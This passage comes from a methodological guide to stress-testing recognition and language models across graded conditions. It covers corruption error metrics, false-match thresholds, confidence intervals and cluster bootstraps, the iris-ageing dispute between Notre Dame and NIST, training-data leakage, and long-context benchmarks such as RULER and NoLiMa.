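Dividing by AlexNet's errors is meant to adjust for some corruptions being harder than others. Fog often hides the object, while a change in brightness seldom does. The division can't change the order of two models on a single corruption, because both have the same divisor, but it does change how much each corruption counts towards the average. According to *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), AlexNet's error is 56.5% for brightness and 92.3% for impulse noise, which scatters wrongly colored pixels over the picture. One percentage point of error on brightness therefore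 counts about 1.6 times as much as one point on impulse noise.

Dividing by AlexNet's errors can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X has errors of 30% on brightness and 80% on impulse noise, and model Y has 36% and 72%. Y has the lower plain average, 54% against 55%. After the division, X scores 69.9 and Y scores 70.9, so X ranks ahead. AlexNet's relative performance on these corruptions is irrelevant to someone buying a camera system in 2026.

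The mCE is also easy to mistake for a percentage of wrong answers. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7, but its average error over the fifteen corruptions, calculated from the published ratios, is about 61%. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that "any baseline will do", even one that gets everything wrong. With such a baseline, the mCE is the average error, which is easier to interpret. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average alongside the mCE, and notes that researchers have used slightly different processing for ImageNet-C. mCE figures from two publications are therefore directly comparable only if both used the same pictures and the same AlexNet errors.

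The *relative* form measures the increase in error rather than the error itself. It subtracts the error on unaltered pictures, E₀ for the model and R₀ for AlexNet, at every level:

relative CE_c = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(R₁ − R₀) + … + (R₅ − R₀)]

The two versions gave very different impressions of the progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50:

| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on unaltered pictures | 43.5% | 23.9% |
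| Average error on corrupted pictures (calculated) | 79% | 61% |
| mCE | 100 | 76.7 |
| Relative mCE | 100 | 105.0 |

ResNet-50 made fewer mistakes under every corruption, but its error rose by about 37 points from unaltered to corrupted pictures, compared with 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the newer networks were more accurate but had barely become more robust in themselves. That is a fair conclusion for a researcher who wants to know what causes robustness. A buyer choosing between these two would still want ResNet-50. (Effective robustness, which a later section covers, is another way to separate robustness from baseline accuracy.)

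The choice of AlexNet matters even more in the relative form. AlexNet's error rises by only 13 points under brightness changes, compared with 49 under impulse noise, so a point of extra loss on brightness counts nearly four times as much. The relative form can also favor a model with a poor baseline, because that model has less performance to lose. In scores that Dünkel and colleagues report, ConvNeXt-B beats CLIP ViT-L/14 on corruption error, 0.36 to 0.45, but CLIP does better on the relative version, 0.23 to 0.69. Both versions average over levels, so they hide the changes in ranking between levels that the same team found.

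Neither version of the score predicts how well a system will perform in use. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by roughly how often each occurs in the world, but their score weights all fifteen corruptions equally.

### Thresholds and false alarms

The measures so far assume that a system answers every time. Many systems instead act only if a score reaches a threshold. Examples are a passport gate and a car that brakes when its detector is confident enough that someone is in the road. Such a system can fail by missing something real or by raising a false alarm.

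The tester should choose the threshold at the baseline, keep it fixed, as in the 2002 study of elapsed time, and remeasure both error rates at every level. Resetting the threshold at each level to restore the original false alarm rate simulates a system that always has a measurement of how severe the current conditions are. That may be worth testing if the developer plans to add a light sensor that adjusts the threshold, but most systems don't run that way.

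In NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) tested face recognition algorithms by using software to draw masks on photographs of travellers and comparing these with photographs from immigration applications. The masks covered the face up to just below the nose, to the usual height or nearly to the eyes. For the median recent algorithm, the share of genuine travellers rejected rose by factors of about 6, 20 and 30 respectively. False matches became slightly rarer, so the masks caused inconvenience but no new security problem.

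NIST then put masks on both photographs, as might happen if an airport photographs masked passengers at check-in and again at the gate. Many algorithms now rejected *fewer* genuine travellers than when only one photograph had a mask. But at the same threshold, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. A threshold set to let through 1 impostor in 100,000 would now let through between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Somebody looking only at rejections would have missed this and thought the condition easier. NIST gives the example of a phone, which a stranger could unlock far more easily if the owner wore a mask in the stored picture. Two algorithms, from the companies Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant, so the problem was avoidable.

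Measuring a low false alarm rate takes a lot of data. If a tester makes N independent impostor comparisons and none of them matches, the true rate is probably below 3/N (with 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 therefore takes at least 300,000 comparisons at each level. Ngan and colleagues made 200 million. They note that the lowest rate they can measure is still somewhat higher than 3/N, because they used the same photographs in many comparisons.

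### How much of a drop could be chance

FERET's lighting set contained 194 probes. If a system gets 80% of 194 items right, its accuracy on all the items of that kind might be a few points higher or lower. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*. For n independent items that are each right or wrong, and an accuracy of a, it is

SE = √(a(1 − a) / n)

For an accuracy of 80% on 194 items, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 194), or about 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, or 80% plus or minus 5.6 points. Intervals calculated this way include the true accuracy in about 95% of tests. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take more than 6,000 items, because halving the width takes four times as many. The formula assumes that the items are a random sample of what the system will encounter, which stored test sets seldom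 are.

Matched pairs reduce the uncertainty about a drop, because the same items are easy or hard at both levels. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends calculating the difference for each item and then the standard error of those differences. For labels photographed at 400 and 50 lux, the difference is 1 if the system reads only the bright photograph, −1 if it reads only the dark one, and 0 otherwise. If b is the share of labels it reads only in the bright photograph and c the share it reads only in the dark one, the drop is b − c and its standard error is

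SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

In the first warehouse example, the system read 55 of 1,000 labels only in bright light and 5 only in the dark, so accuracy dropped by 5 points, plus or minus 1.5. Using different labels at each light level would have widened the margin to 1.8 points. Pairing helped only a little because the system read nearly every label, and only 15 failed at both levels. If 195 had failed at both levels, accuracy would have fallen from 80% to 75%. The paired margin would still be 1.5 points, but the unpaired margin would be 3.7.

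In that second case, the paired comparison shows that the drop is almost certainly not due to chance. Separate intervals around each accuracy could hide this, because the interval for bright light (77.5 to 82.5%) overlaps the one for dim light (72.3 to 77.7%). The tester should therefore put the interval on the drop itself.

Some systems also give different answers to the same input, as language models usually do. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this variation from the variation due to the choice of questions. In his example, two models each score around 50% on a set of 164 programming problems. With unpaired scores, the models must differ by 11 points before the difference is statistically significant. Pairing the scores lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated answers to each problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. The same calculation applies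 to one model at two levels of a condition. Wang finds that on most language-model tests, the variation between repeated answers is larger than what remains between questions after pairing, so repeating each question is often worthwhile, though it cannot make up for having too few questions.

### Items that come in groups

The formulas above assume that test items are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the thousand labels come from 50 customers with 20 labels each. A customer with a faulty printer may supply 20 labels that all fail. In the extreme case where each customer's labels all succeed or all fail, the test has only 50 independent items. The interval around 80% would then be 11 points either way, instead of the 2.5 that the simple formula gives.

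The same thing happens with several photographs of one person or successive frames of one street. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small, so the true ones are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

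One remedy is the *cluster bootstrap*, which estimates the uncertainty by redrawing whole groups:

1. Draw 50 customers at random from the 50 in the test, allowing repeats, so some customers appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the labels of each customer drawn, with both the bright and the dark photograph of each label, so the pairs stay together.
3. Calculate the drop in accuracy.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the drops is the interval.

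Each group the bootstrap redraws should be the largest unit whose members might fail together. In a test of face recognition this is the person, and in a test of a driving system it is the scene or the whole drive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* likewise redraws whole questions, because different wordings of one question tend to get similar answers. With only a few groups, the bootstrap usually makes the interval too narrow, and the tester needs more people or scenes rather than more pictures of the same ones.

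The standalone software library *evalci* (2026) does these paired and grouped calculations for language-model tests. Its methods are decades old, so the tester's main job is to record which items belong together.

### Many cells, some false discoveries

The 41-cell design for the label reader allows 40 comparisons with the baseline. If none of the conditions has an effect and each comparison has the usual 5% risk of a false positive, the tester should expect two "significant" differences. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be 87%.

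The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of comparisons. Each of the 40 comparisons then gets a risk of 0.125%, and its interval extends ±3.2 standard errors instead of ±1.96. With 194 items and a score of 80%, the interval widens from ±5.6 points to ±9.3. The wider interval is reasonable for a formal claim that a particular condition causes harm.

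It is too strict for a first search for weaknesses, where missing a real failure is worse than checking a false one. For that search, the tester can use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries among the cells it flags. For each cell, the tester calculates a p-value, which is the chance of a difference at least this large if the condition had no effect. The tester sorts the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no larger than its position in the list times 0.05/40. The tester then flags the cell with that p-value and every cell before it in the list.

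Even after a correction, the worst of 41 cells probably looks worse than it is, because a cell can come last partly through bad luck. The tester should measure it again with new items before reporting how bad it is. Naming two or three main comparisons in advance and treating the rest as exploratory also helps.

### Reporting a limit instead of an average

The last level at which a model meets a requirement is especially sensitive to chance, because a one-point difference in accuracy can move it by a whole level. At level 3, models A and B score 78% and 77%. With 1,000 independent items, the lower ends of their intervals are 75.4% and 74.4%. A tester who requires the lower end to be above 75% would pass A up to level 3 but B only up to level 2, although their level 3 scores are practically equal.

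When a condition varies on a continuous scale, as distance does, testers can estimate a limit that falls between the levels they tested. *Perception Characteristics Distance* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this kind for systems that detect cars and pedestrians for self-driving vehicles. The measure, PCD, is the greatest distance at which a system still has the required probability of detecting an object with the required quality.

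They score each detection by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the system's confidence. The other is the overlap between the box it drew and the correct box, calculated as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. They fit a smooth curve of the score against distance, and find the distances at which the scatter around the curve changes. Assuming that the scores around the curve follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution, they calculate the chance that a detection at distance x scores above a threshold y*. The PCD is

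PCD = the largest x for which P(score > y*) > p*

The tester chooses both y* and p*. Suppose y* is 0.5, p* is 0.8, and two systems each have an average score of 0.6 at 60 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.1 for the first system's scores and 0.2 for the second's, about 84% of the first system's scores exceed 0.5, but only 69% of the second's do. 60 metres is therefore within the first system's limit but beyond the second's, even though their average scores are the same.

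Jiang and colleagues tested the measure on a track in Virginia with towers that make artificial rain. A vehicle with cameras recorded a red car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 metres. The dataset, SensorRainFall, has 1,231 images taken in clear daylight, rainy daylight, a rainy night and a rainy night under streetlights. The dummy needed a plastic poncho in the rain, and pilot tests showed that the poncho made the dummy easier to see. The team therefore kept the poncho on in dry weather too, so that it wouldn't confound the comparison.

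The design included no clear night, so it can't separate the effect of darkness from the joint effect of darkness and rain. The amount of rain is also unclear, because the main text gives 64 millimetres an hour and the supplement gives 20 and 40.

Here are the results for detecting the car, as *Perception Characteristics Distance* gives them. Each figure is the PCD in metres, averaged over many combinations of y* and p*:

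| Detector | Clear daylight | Rainy daylight | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 104.9 | 57.2 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| Grounding DINO | 92.7 | 86.6 | 29.6 | 34.3 |
| YOLOX | 73.1 | 52.4 | 23.8 | 32.2 |
| DyHead | 71.0 | 66.0 | 21.5 | 37.1 |
| GLIP | 60.2 | 42.6 | 37.3 | 34.3 |

Deformable DETR had the longest range in clear daylight and by far the shortest on a rainy night, while GLIP went from the shortest to the longest. Range also depends on the object, and for the pedestrian no detector averaged more than 28 metres in clear daylight.

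On the rainy night, the PCD also disagreed with average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors. DyHead had a slightly higher average precision than GLIP (0.144 against 0.133), but GLIP's average PCD was 16 metres longer. GLIP's scores were higher and steadier over most of the range. The PCD and the standard measures broadly agreed in 11 of the 16 experiments.

A distance is more useful to an engineer than an average precision of 0.144, because the engineer can compare it with a car's stopping distance. But the figures in the table average over lenient and strict thresholds, so they aren't safe distances, and the averaging brings back the problem that a limit was supposed to solve. An engineer needs the PCD for one chosen pair of thresholds. Jiang and colleagues set both to 0.5 in their example of a safety envelope, so nearly half the detections may fall short at the limit.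 That might be acceptable for a system that combines many frames, but it is lax for one that acts on a single frame.

The formula also takes the *largest* distance that qualifies. If a detector fails between 40 and 50 metres and recovers at 60, the PCD can be 60 metres or more. To set a safety limit, the tester should stop at the first failure.

The PCD also doesn't account for false alarms. Every picture scored contains the object, and the test uses only each model's most confident detection of it, so a detector that reported cars everywhere would not score worse. The score also depends on confidence, so a developer could lengthen the PCD by making the system report higher confidence without improving its detection.

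The scatter used to calculate the PCD describes how much the detector's output varies from picture to picture, not how uncertain the estimated distance is. The distances come without intervals, and the cluster bootstrap couldn't supply a useful one for cars in general because all the pictures show the same red car.

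## Testing across elapsed time

To test the label reader in dim light, a tester can lower the lamps, take photographs, raise the lamps and measure again. But nobody can make a face six years older for an afternoon, or make it young again to repeat the baseline. The tester has to wait or use pictures that somebody took years ago. Meanwhile, cameras wear out, staff move the lamps and regular users learn where to stand. A loss over time can therefore have three kinds of cause:

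- *Ageing of the subject* is a lasting change in the thing the system recognises, such as a face that wrinkles or a printed label that fades.
- *Change in the world* affects what reaches the system. For example, customers may adopt a new label design.
- *Change in collection* affects how the data come about. The lens may get dusty, or somebody may change the rules for which pictures to keep.

Each cause needs a different remedy. An aged face needs a new reference photograph, a new label design requires retraining, and a dusty lens needs cleaning.

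### Designs that separate the causes

Biometric testers most often bring the same people back for repeated sessions. This gives matched pairs, but it mixes the effects of ageing with those of anything else that changed between sessions. A tester can photograph a dummy head at every session to detect a change in the camera or lamps, but the dummy won't show how people react to that change, such as by squinting under a brighter lamp or having their pupils shrink.

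For a trained model, the tester can end the training data at a chosen date and test the model on each later period. This measures how fast the model goes out of date, but not whether any decline comes from changes in the world or in the camera.

The cleanest test records old and new items on the same day, with the same camera and procedure. A tester can measure fading by photographing ten-day-old labels next to fresh copies of them, and can measure the effect of a new label design by printing the old and new designs on the same day.

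| Design | Ageing of the subject | Change in the world | Change in collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same people, repeated sessions | Included | Mostly kept out by a controlled room | Included unless checks rule it out |
| Training cut at a date, later periods tested | Usually kept out, because the items are new | Included | Included |
| Old labels and fresh copies, photographed today | Isolated | Kept out | Kept out |
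| Old and new designs, printed and photographed today | Kept out | Isolated | Kept out |

Researchers cannot recreate a person's eye as it was in 2016, so studies of human ageing have to use repeated sessions or old records. Researchers who studied the iris with one method reached the opposite conclusion from those who used the other.

### Notre Dame finds more errors after longer gaps

Developers of iris recognition long assumed that one enrolment, or reference picture, would last a lifetime. Baker, Bowyer and colleagues tested this in *Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, using pictures of 23 people that the University of Notre Dame took between 2004 and 2008 with the same camera in the same studio. They compared pairs of pictures taken at most 120 days apart with pairs taken at least 1,200 days apart.

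False rejections of genuine pairs rose by about 150%, 70% and 40% with the three algorithms tested. Scores for pairs from different people didn't change. All three algorithms gave 34 of the 46 irises a worse average score after the long gap.

Baker and colleagues then ruled out three possible confounds. Nobody had started or stopped wearing contact lenses, and eyelids didn't cover noticeably more of the iris in later pictures. To check for wear in the camera, the researchers photographed 77 people in three sessions two weeks apart, with a rarely used camera of the same model for the second session.

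They also ruled out pupil size, though less convincingly. A pupil that widens or narrows distorts the iris around it, so two pictures match less well if the pupils differ in size. Irises whose pupil difference grew more tended to lose more similarity, with a rank correlation of 0.217. Baker and colleagues called this minimal, but with 46 independent irises it would be about two standard errors from zero, so it is hardly evidence that pupils played no part.

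Fenker and Bowyer (2012), in *Analysis of Template Aging in Iris Biometrics*, reported that false rejections rose by 153% over three years, with a 95% interval from 85% to 307%. When errors are rare, a large relative increase can be a small absolute one. Mehrotra, Vatsa and colleagues (2013), in *Does Iris Change Over Time?*, ran one commercial algorithm on the 2004–2008 pictures and found that false rejections rose from 0.56% to 0.92%. That is an increase of 64%, or about one extra rejection in 280 attempts.

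### NIST finds almost no drift

The Notre Dame results made news, and government agencies asked NIST to look into them. In *IREX VI*, Tabassi, Quinn and Chumakov used the logs of NEXUS, a Canadian program that lets enrolled travellers cross the border by looking into a camera at a kiosk. They selected 7,876 people who had used NEXUS at least 40 times over four to nine years.

The logs give a *Hamming distance* for each crossing, which is roughly the share of bits that differ between the codes the software computes from two iris pictures. It is 0 for identical codes and about 0.5 for unrelated ones. Tabassi and colleagues fitted a *mixed-effects model*, which gives every eye its own starting point and its own trend. Leaving out terms for pupil size and the camera, it is

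HD = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ) · t + noise

where t is the time since enrolment, a and b are the averages for everybody, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the deviations of eye i from those averages.

The individual terms matter because people use the system in different years. Suppose Ann's distances rise from 0.20 to 0.22 over years 0 to 2, and Ben's, which are lower because he has a clearer reference picture, rise from 0.08 to 0.10 over years 3 to 5. Both get worse by 0.01 a year, but a single line fitted to all their results falls by almost 0.03 a year because the later results are all Ben's.

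Tabassi and colleagues estimated that iris-match distances drift by an average of 8 × 10⁻⁷ a day, or 0.003 over ten years, and concluded that an average iris would remain usable for decades at that rate. By comparison, one person's distances ordinarily vary from visit to visit with a standard deviation of 0.04, and using different cameras for enrolment and crossing adds 0.05.

### Why the two sides disagreed

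Tabassi and colleagues also reanalysed a set of Notre Dame pictures from 2008 to 2010. They found the same rise in errors, but also that pupils were generally smaller in 2010. When they corrected the scores for pupil size, most of the effect of elapsed time disappeared. Grother, Matey and Quinn, in a 2015 reply to critics also titled *IREX VI*, add that the median ratio of pupil to iris size fell by 0.09 between spring and autumn 2009. Lifelong ageing is far too slow to explain that drop, so something in the room had probably changed, most likely the light.

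Pupils also shrink with age, so Ortiz, Bowyer and Flynn, in *A Linear Regression Analysis of the Effects of Age Related Pupil Dilation*, count pupil change as one way in which elapsed time causes errors. This is reasonable because slow shrinkage is a mediator of ageing, just as shutter blur is a mediator of darkness in the warehouse. A change of room light between semesters is a confound, however, and subtracting all pupil differences removes the effect of shrinkage along with the effect of the light.

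Bowyer, in *Comments on Iris Template Aging and IREX VI*, gives the drift in Notre Dame's data with and without a term for pupil difference. Here are his figures next to NIST's, extended to ten years for comparison:

| Estimate | Drift in Hamming distance per day | Over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Notre Dame data, simple line | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.128 |
| Notre Dame data, with pupil difference | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.051 |
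| NEXUS logs, mixed-effects model | 0.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.003 |

The pupil term removes 60% of Notre Dame's drift, but the remaining drift is still about 18 times NIST's estimate. Some of it may come from fitting one line to everybody, a method Grother and colleagues reject for the reason Ann and Ben illustrate.

The NEXUS logs also have problems. Ortiz (2015) examined a larger set of them and found that they contain only successful matches, so if a traveller's first picture fails and the kiosk takes another, the log omits the failed attempt. The operators also lowered the permitted distance several times as more people enrolled, which would have cut more of the worst scores from later years and could hide a rise. For the right eye, they switched between two matching procedures that gave very different scores. Travellers also used different kiosks in different years, perhaps with different lighting.

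Grother and colleagues answer that an iris is still usable if a second attempt succeeds seconds after a careless first one, and that an ageing iris would produce rising distances before the system refused the person. They also calculate that removing Notre Dame's scores above 0.27, the limit in the NEXUS data, would lower the simple-line drift only from 3.5 to 3.0 × 10⁻⁵. The missing failures are therefore unlikely to explain a forty-fold difference, but the calculation doesn't account for the changes in threshold and procedure.

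The two sides also used different measures. Notre Dame counted rejections, which depend on the few worst scores, while NIST estimated a change in the average. Suppose a system's distances are normally distributed with an average of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and it rejects anything above 0.27. It then rejects 0.135% of genuine attempts. Raising the average by 0.01 more than doubles that, to 0.30%. But the drift NIST estimated over three years would raise rejections by only about 7%, so the difference in measures doesn't explain the dispute either.

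Finally, the studies defined ageing differently. The international testing standard counts any rise in errors caused by changes over time in the body, the sensor or how people present themselves to it. NIST counted only irreversible changes to the healthy eye. The University of Notre Dame's *Notre Dame researchers point to errors in NIST report on iris aging* accepts that NIST could be right about its narrower question without contradicting the earlier studies.

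Notre Dame's results are good evidence that a system can reject more people after a few years, but poor evidence that the iris itself is the reason. NIST's results are good evidence that regular travellers' irises remain recognisable, but they can't show how often a first attempt fails after nine years, which a border agency needs to know to plan its queues.

Mehrotra and colleagues tried to find the cause by inspecting the rejected pictures. In one comparison across a year, all 17 false rejections involved the same blurred photograph. They argue against ageing as the cause because it should make every picture of a person fail after the same gap, whereas some failed and others from the same session passed. But ageing could contribute without making every picture fail, because a slow drift would first bring scores closer to the threshold, where a little blur would be enough to cause some rejections.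 To separate the effects of ageing and image quality, a tester has to compare pairs of equal quality at short and long gaps.

### Children's irises over nine years

Venkataswamy, Imtiaz and Schuckers (2025), in *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition*, followed 276 children aged 4 to 12 at enrolment. They used one model of camera throughout and compared each child's first pictures with all those taken later, up to a gap of eight and a half years. The false rejection rate averaged 0.20% with VeriEye, a commercial program, and 0.33% with the open-source OpenIris.

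The rates rose between the early and late intervals, from 0.10% to 0.20% for VeriEye and from 0.07% to 0.33% for OpenIris. One interval had a much higher rate, with 8 failures in 330 comparisons. Venkataswamy and colleagues attribute this to the pandemic, which reduced the number of children in that interval. All 164 failing pairs in the study came from 26 children, so a tester should calculate the uncertainty by resampling children and keeping each child's comparisons together, as in the cluster bootstrap.

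The researchers chose the acceptance thresholds using all nine years of data. For OpenIris, this cut false rejections from 2.65% to 0.29%. Choosing them this way is reasonable for describing what the program can do, but a school that enrolled its pupils in 2016 couldn't have done it. A forecast should use a threshold set on the early sessions or on other children.

The study also had to deal with a problem that no amount of data removes:

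age at test = age at enrolment + elapsed time

A child enrolled at 5 and tested six years later is 11, and so is a child enrolled at 8 and tested three years later. Comparing them keeps the age at test constant but changes both the age at enrolment and the time between enrolment and test. Any two of these quantities determine the third, so the tester can never vary one alone. Statisticians call this the *age-period-cohort problem*.

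Venkataswamy and colleagues fitted models with different pairs of these quantities. They conclude that VeriEye's decline reflects differences in development between children enrolled at different ages, while OpenIris shows some true ageing. The design doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the alternative models fitted about equally well and elapsed time remained a significant factor in all of them. The researchers also suggest that an enrolment at age 7 or older could last 10 to 12 years, which is longer than any gap they tested.

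They also found that poor pictures caused most failures. Children the programs rejected at one session often passed at a later one, when the picture was better.

### Faces

The loss of 5 points a year in the 2002 vendor test came from older algorithms, so it does not show how much ageing still harms face recognition. Grother and colleagues mention that researchers at Michigan State University have since applied mixed-effects models to faces. In *Longitudinal Study of Automatic Face Recognition* (2018), Best-Rowden and Jain of that university analysed two large collections of police photographs. Similarity scores fell with time, but a commercial system could still recognise 99% of people about six years later at a false accept rate of 0.01%.

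That result doesn't apply to children, whose faces grow as well as age. A tester who needs a current figure for passports should also record each person's age in both photographs, since the age-period-cohort problem applies to faces too.

### A third of a second

Elapsed time can also be very short. For *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Neighbouring frames can differ a lot if the camera swings round, so four people reviewed more than 70,000 pairs of frames and removed about a fifth as dissimilar or wrongly labelled.

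Each classifier first labelled the central frames of the videos. Its accuracy was then recalculated after replacing each central frame with the neighbour it did worst on, so that one error among about twenty frames counted as a failure. Median accuracy fell by 16 points on one set of videos and 10 on the other. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained further on video frames fell from 80.8% to 65.7%.

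This drop compares accuracy on one frame with accuracy on a set of about twenty, from both before and after it, where a single error counts as a failure. It therefore doesn't mean that accuracy falls by 15 points in a third of a second. A classifier with a 98% chance of getting each frame right, independently of the others, would get all twenty right only 67% of the time. An earlier study that Shankar and colleagues cite found that the best classifiers lost only about 3% over similar gaps, but it used a different measure and no human review.

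The worst-frame score suits a system that acts on single frames. If the system combines several frames before deciding, the tester should score the combined decision. The test uses elapsed time as a convenient source of small natural changes in pose, blur and position, not to study ageing.

### Models that go out of date

Even if a model's parameters stay fixed, the data it receives can become less like its training data over time. Suppose the developer trains the label reader on photographs taken up to the end of 2024. It reads 97% of labels from that period and 90% of those from late 2025. Some of the newer labels may be harder to read. As with the dark photographs, the developer can check this by training a second copy on the same number of photographs, including some from late 2025. If the second copy reads 96% of the late-2025 labels it wasn't trained on, 6 of the 7 lost percentage points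 come from the first copy being out of date.

The second copy doesn't show why the first one fell behind. If the warehouse replaced its camera in June 2025, the six-point gap may come from the camera, new label designs or both. Photographing a batch of old-design labels with the new camera would help separate the two causes.

*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied the date cut to five datasets, including yearbook portraits, patient records and news headlines. Performance was about 20% lower on average in the later periods, and none of the 13 training methods tested closed the gap. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) did the same with language models. The models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and the later the text, the worse they did. Larger models had the same problem, but updating a model with new text reduced it. Those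 models were far smaller than today's, so the size of the loss is out of date, but the test design is still useful.

### When leaked answers look like a time effect

Language models learn from text up to a *cutoff date*. A tester can compare their scores on questions from before and after that date, but the older questions and their answers may have been online when the developer collected the training text. A model can then recall an answer instead of working it out. This *leakage* raises the score on older questions, so performance appears to decline on newer ones.

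Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, regardless of when the problems were written. If 30% of the older problems leaked into its training data and it recalls all of those, it scores 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 100% = 72% on the older problems and 60% on the newer ones. The leak causes the whole 12-point drop, even though it could look like an effect of changes in the world.

*MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by testing models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out. It found strong signs of leakage for the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school-level contest whose problems were already widely available. Competitions vary in difficulty from year to year, so a lower score on a new one does not by itself prove leakage.

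For questions about facts and events, the tester can separate leakage from change in the world by recording two dates for each question, when somebody wrote it and when its subject matter dates from. These scores are invented:

| | Question written before the cutoff | Question written after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Subject matter from before the cutoff | 72% | 60% |
| Subject matter from after the cutoff | (impossible) | 51% |

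A plain before-and-after comparison would show a loss of 21 points. In the top row, 12 of those points are lost when the questions are new but the material is old, which points to leakage. In the right-hand column, the other 9 are lost when the new questions cover newer material. This breakdown is valid only if the same people write all the new questions to the same standard, and if the new questions about old material are as hard as the old ones.

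A second model with a later cutoff provides another check. Suppose the first model's cutoff is in March and the second's is in September. If each model's score drops only on questions from after its own cutoff, the first model's drop can't be explained simply by harder questions from March onwards. This check doesn't separate leakage from missing knowledge, since both depend on the cutoff. The tester also has to switch off web search, which would let a model look up newer answers, and ask the developer whether any later training used text from after the stated cutoff.

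## Language models: changing the context, the wording and the type of input

Dimming the lamps over a parcel doesn't change the routing code on its label, but changing the text given to a language model can change the correct answer. One added sentence can make a different answer correct, and two wordings that look equivalent may not be. Levels are also harder to define. A tester can count the words around a question, but nobody can say how many steps separate a Glasgow accent from a Texan one. A staged test of a language model therefore needs a reproducible scale and a check at every level that the answer key is still correct.

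### Adding text around a fixed question

A language model's *context* is all the text it receives before it answers, including instructions, documents, earlier conversation and the question. Developers measure its length in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A token averages about three quarters of an English word. Context length is the easiest condition to stage, because software can add exact amounts of text around a question without changing the question.

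The simplest test of this kind hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long text, the "haystack", and asks for it. Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RULER*, extended the idea to 13 tasks. In some, the model has to find one or more numbers. In others it follows a chain of variables (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1), picks out the most common words in a list, or answers a question from one paragraph among many irrelevant ones. They tested six lengths, doubling from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 examples of each task at each length. They picked tasks that most models did well at the shortest length, so that scores had room to fall. Here are some of the average scores from 2024:

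| Model | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7% | 95.9% | 95.9% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 96.6% | 93.2% | 87.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 96.5% | 94.8% | 88.4% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 96.9% | 94.1% | 79.8% | 53.7% |
| LWM (7B) | 82.3% | 69.1% | 68.1% | 65.0% |

The first four models are within half a point of each other at 4K and 41 points apart at 128K.

Hsieh and colleagues also report an *effective length*, the longest text at which a model still beats a fixed score of 85.6%, an older model's score at 4K. LWM never reaches that score, so it has no effective length in the tested range. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) instead sets the threshold at 85% of the model's own score on short texts. By that rule, with 4K as the short text, LWM would be effective up to 16K, where it scores 73.7%. Effective lengths from different papers are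 therefore comparable only if the papers use the same rule.

RULER's tasks often repeat the words of the question next to the answer, so a model can find the answer by matching words. NoLiMa removes this overlap. In one example, the planted sentence is that a character, Yuki, lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden. The team took the surrounding text from books, then filtered and reviewed it to remove passages that might suggest another answer. GPT-4o scored 99.3% on short texts and 69.7% at 32K tokens.

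The difference between the two tests is clear in small open models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2% at 4K to 75.4% at 32K on one of RULER's question-answering tasks, and from 30.6% to 4.0% on NoLiMa. The model had probably lost most of its ability on NoLiMa before 4K, so a test of this model needs a baseline well below that length.

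Models split text into tokens differently, so the same text can have a different length in tokens for each model. For this reason, *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) sets the length of its NoLiMa texts in characters, from 10,000 to 1 million. A tester who measures length in tokens should name the tokenizer used.

### Results on current models

*Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) describes RULER as largely saturated for frontier models, which means that the test is now too easy for them. Newer tests require models to do more than find a passage.

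In *LEAPS*, Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models at context lengths from 8K to 512K. In one task, the model reads a description of 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, then a long list of swaps, and has to work out where the balls on one table end up. At 512K, leading models including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were close to perfect at finding facts, but on the cups task and two similar ones they often did no better than a naive strategy such as random guessing. Across all models and tasks, some scores fell by as much as 80% between 8K and 128K.

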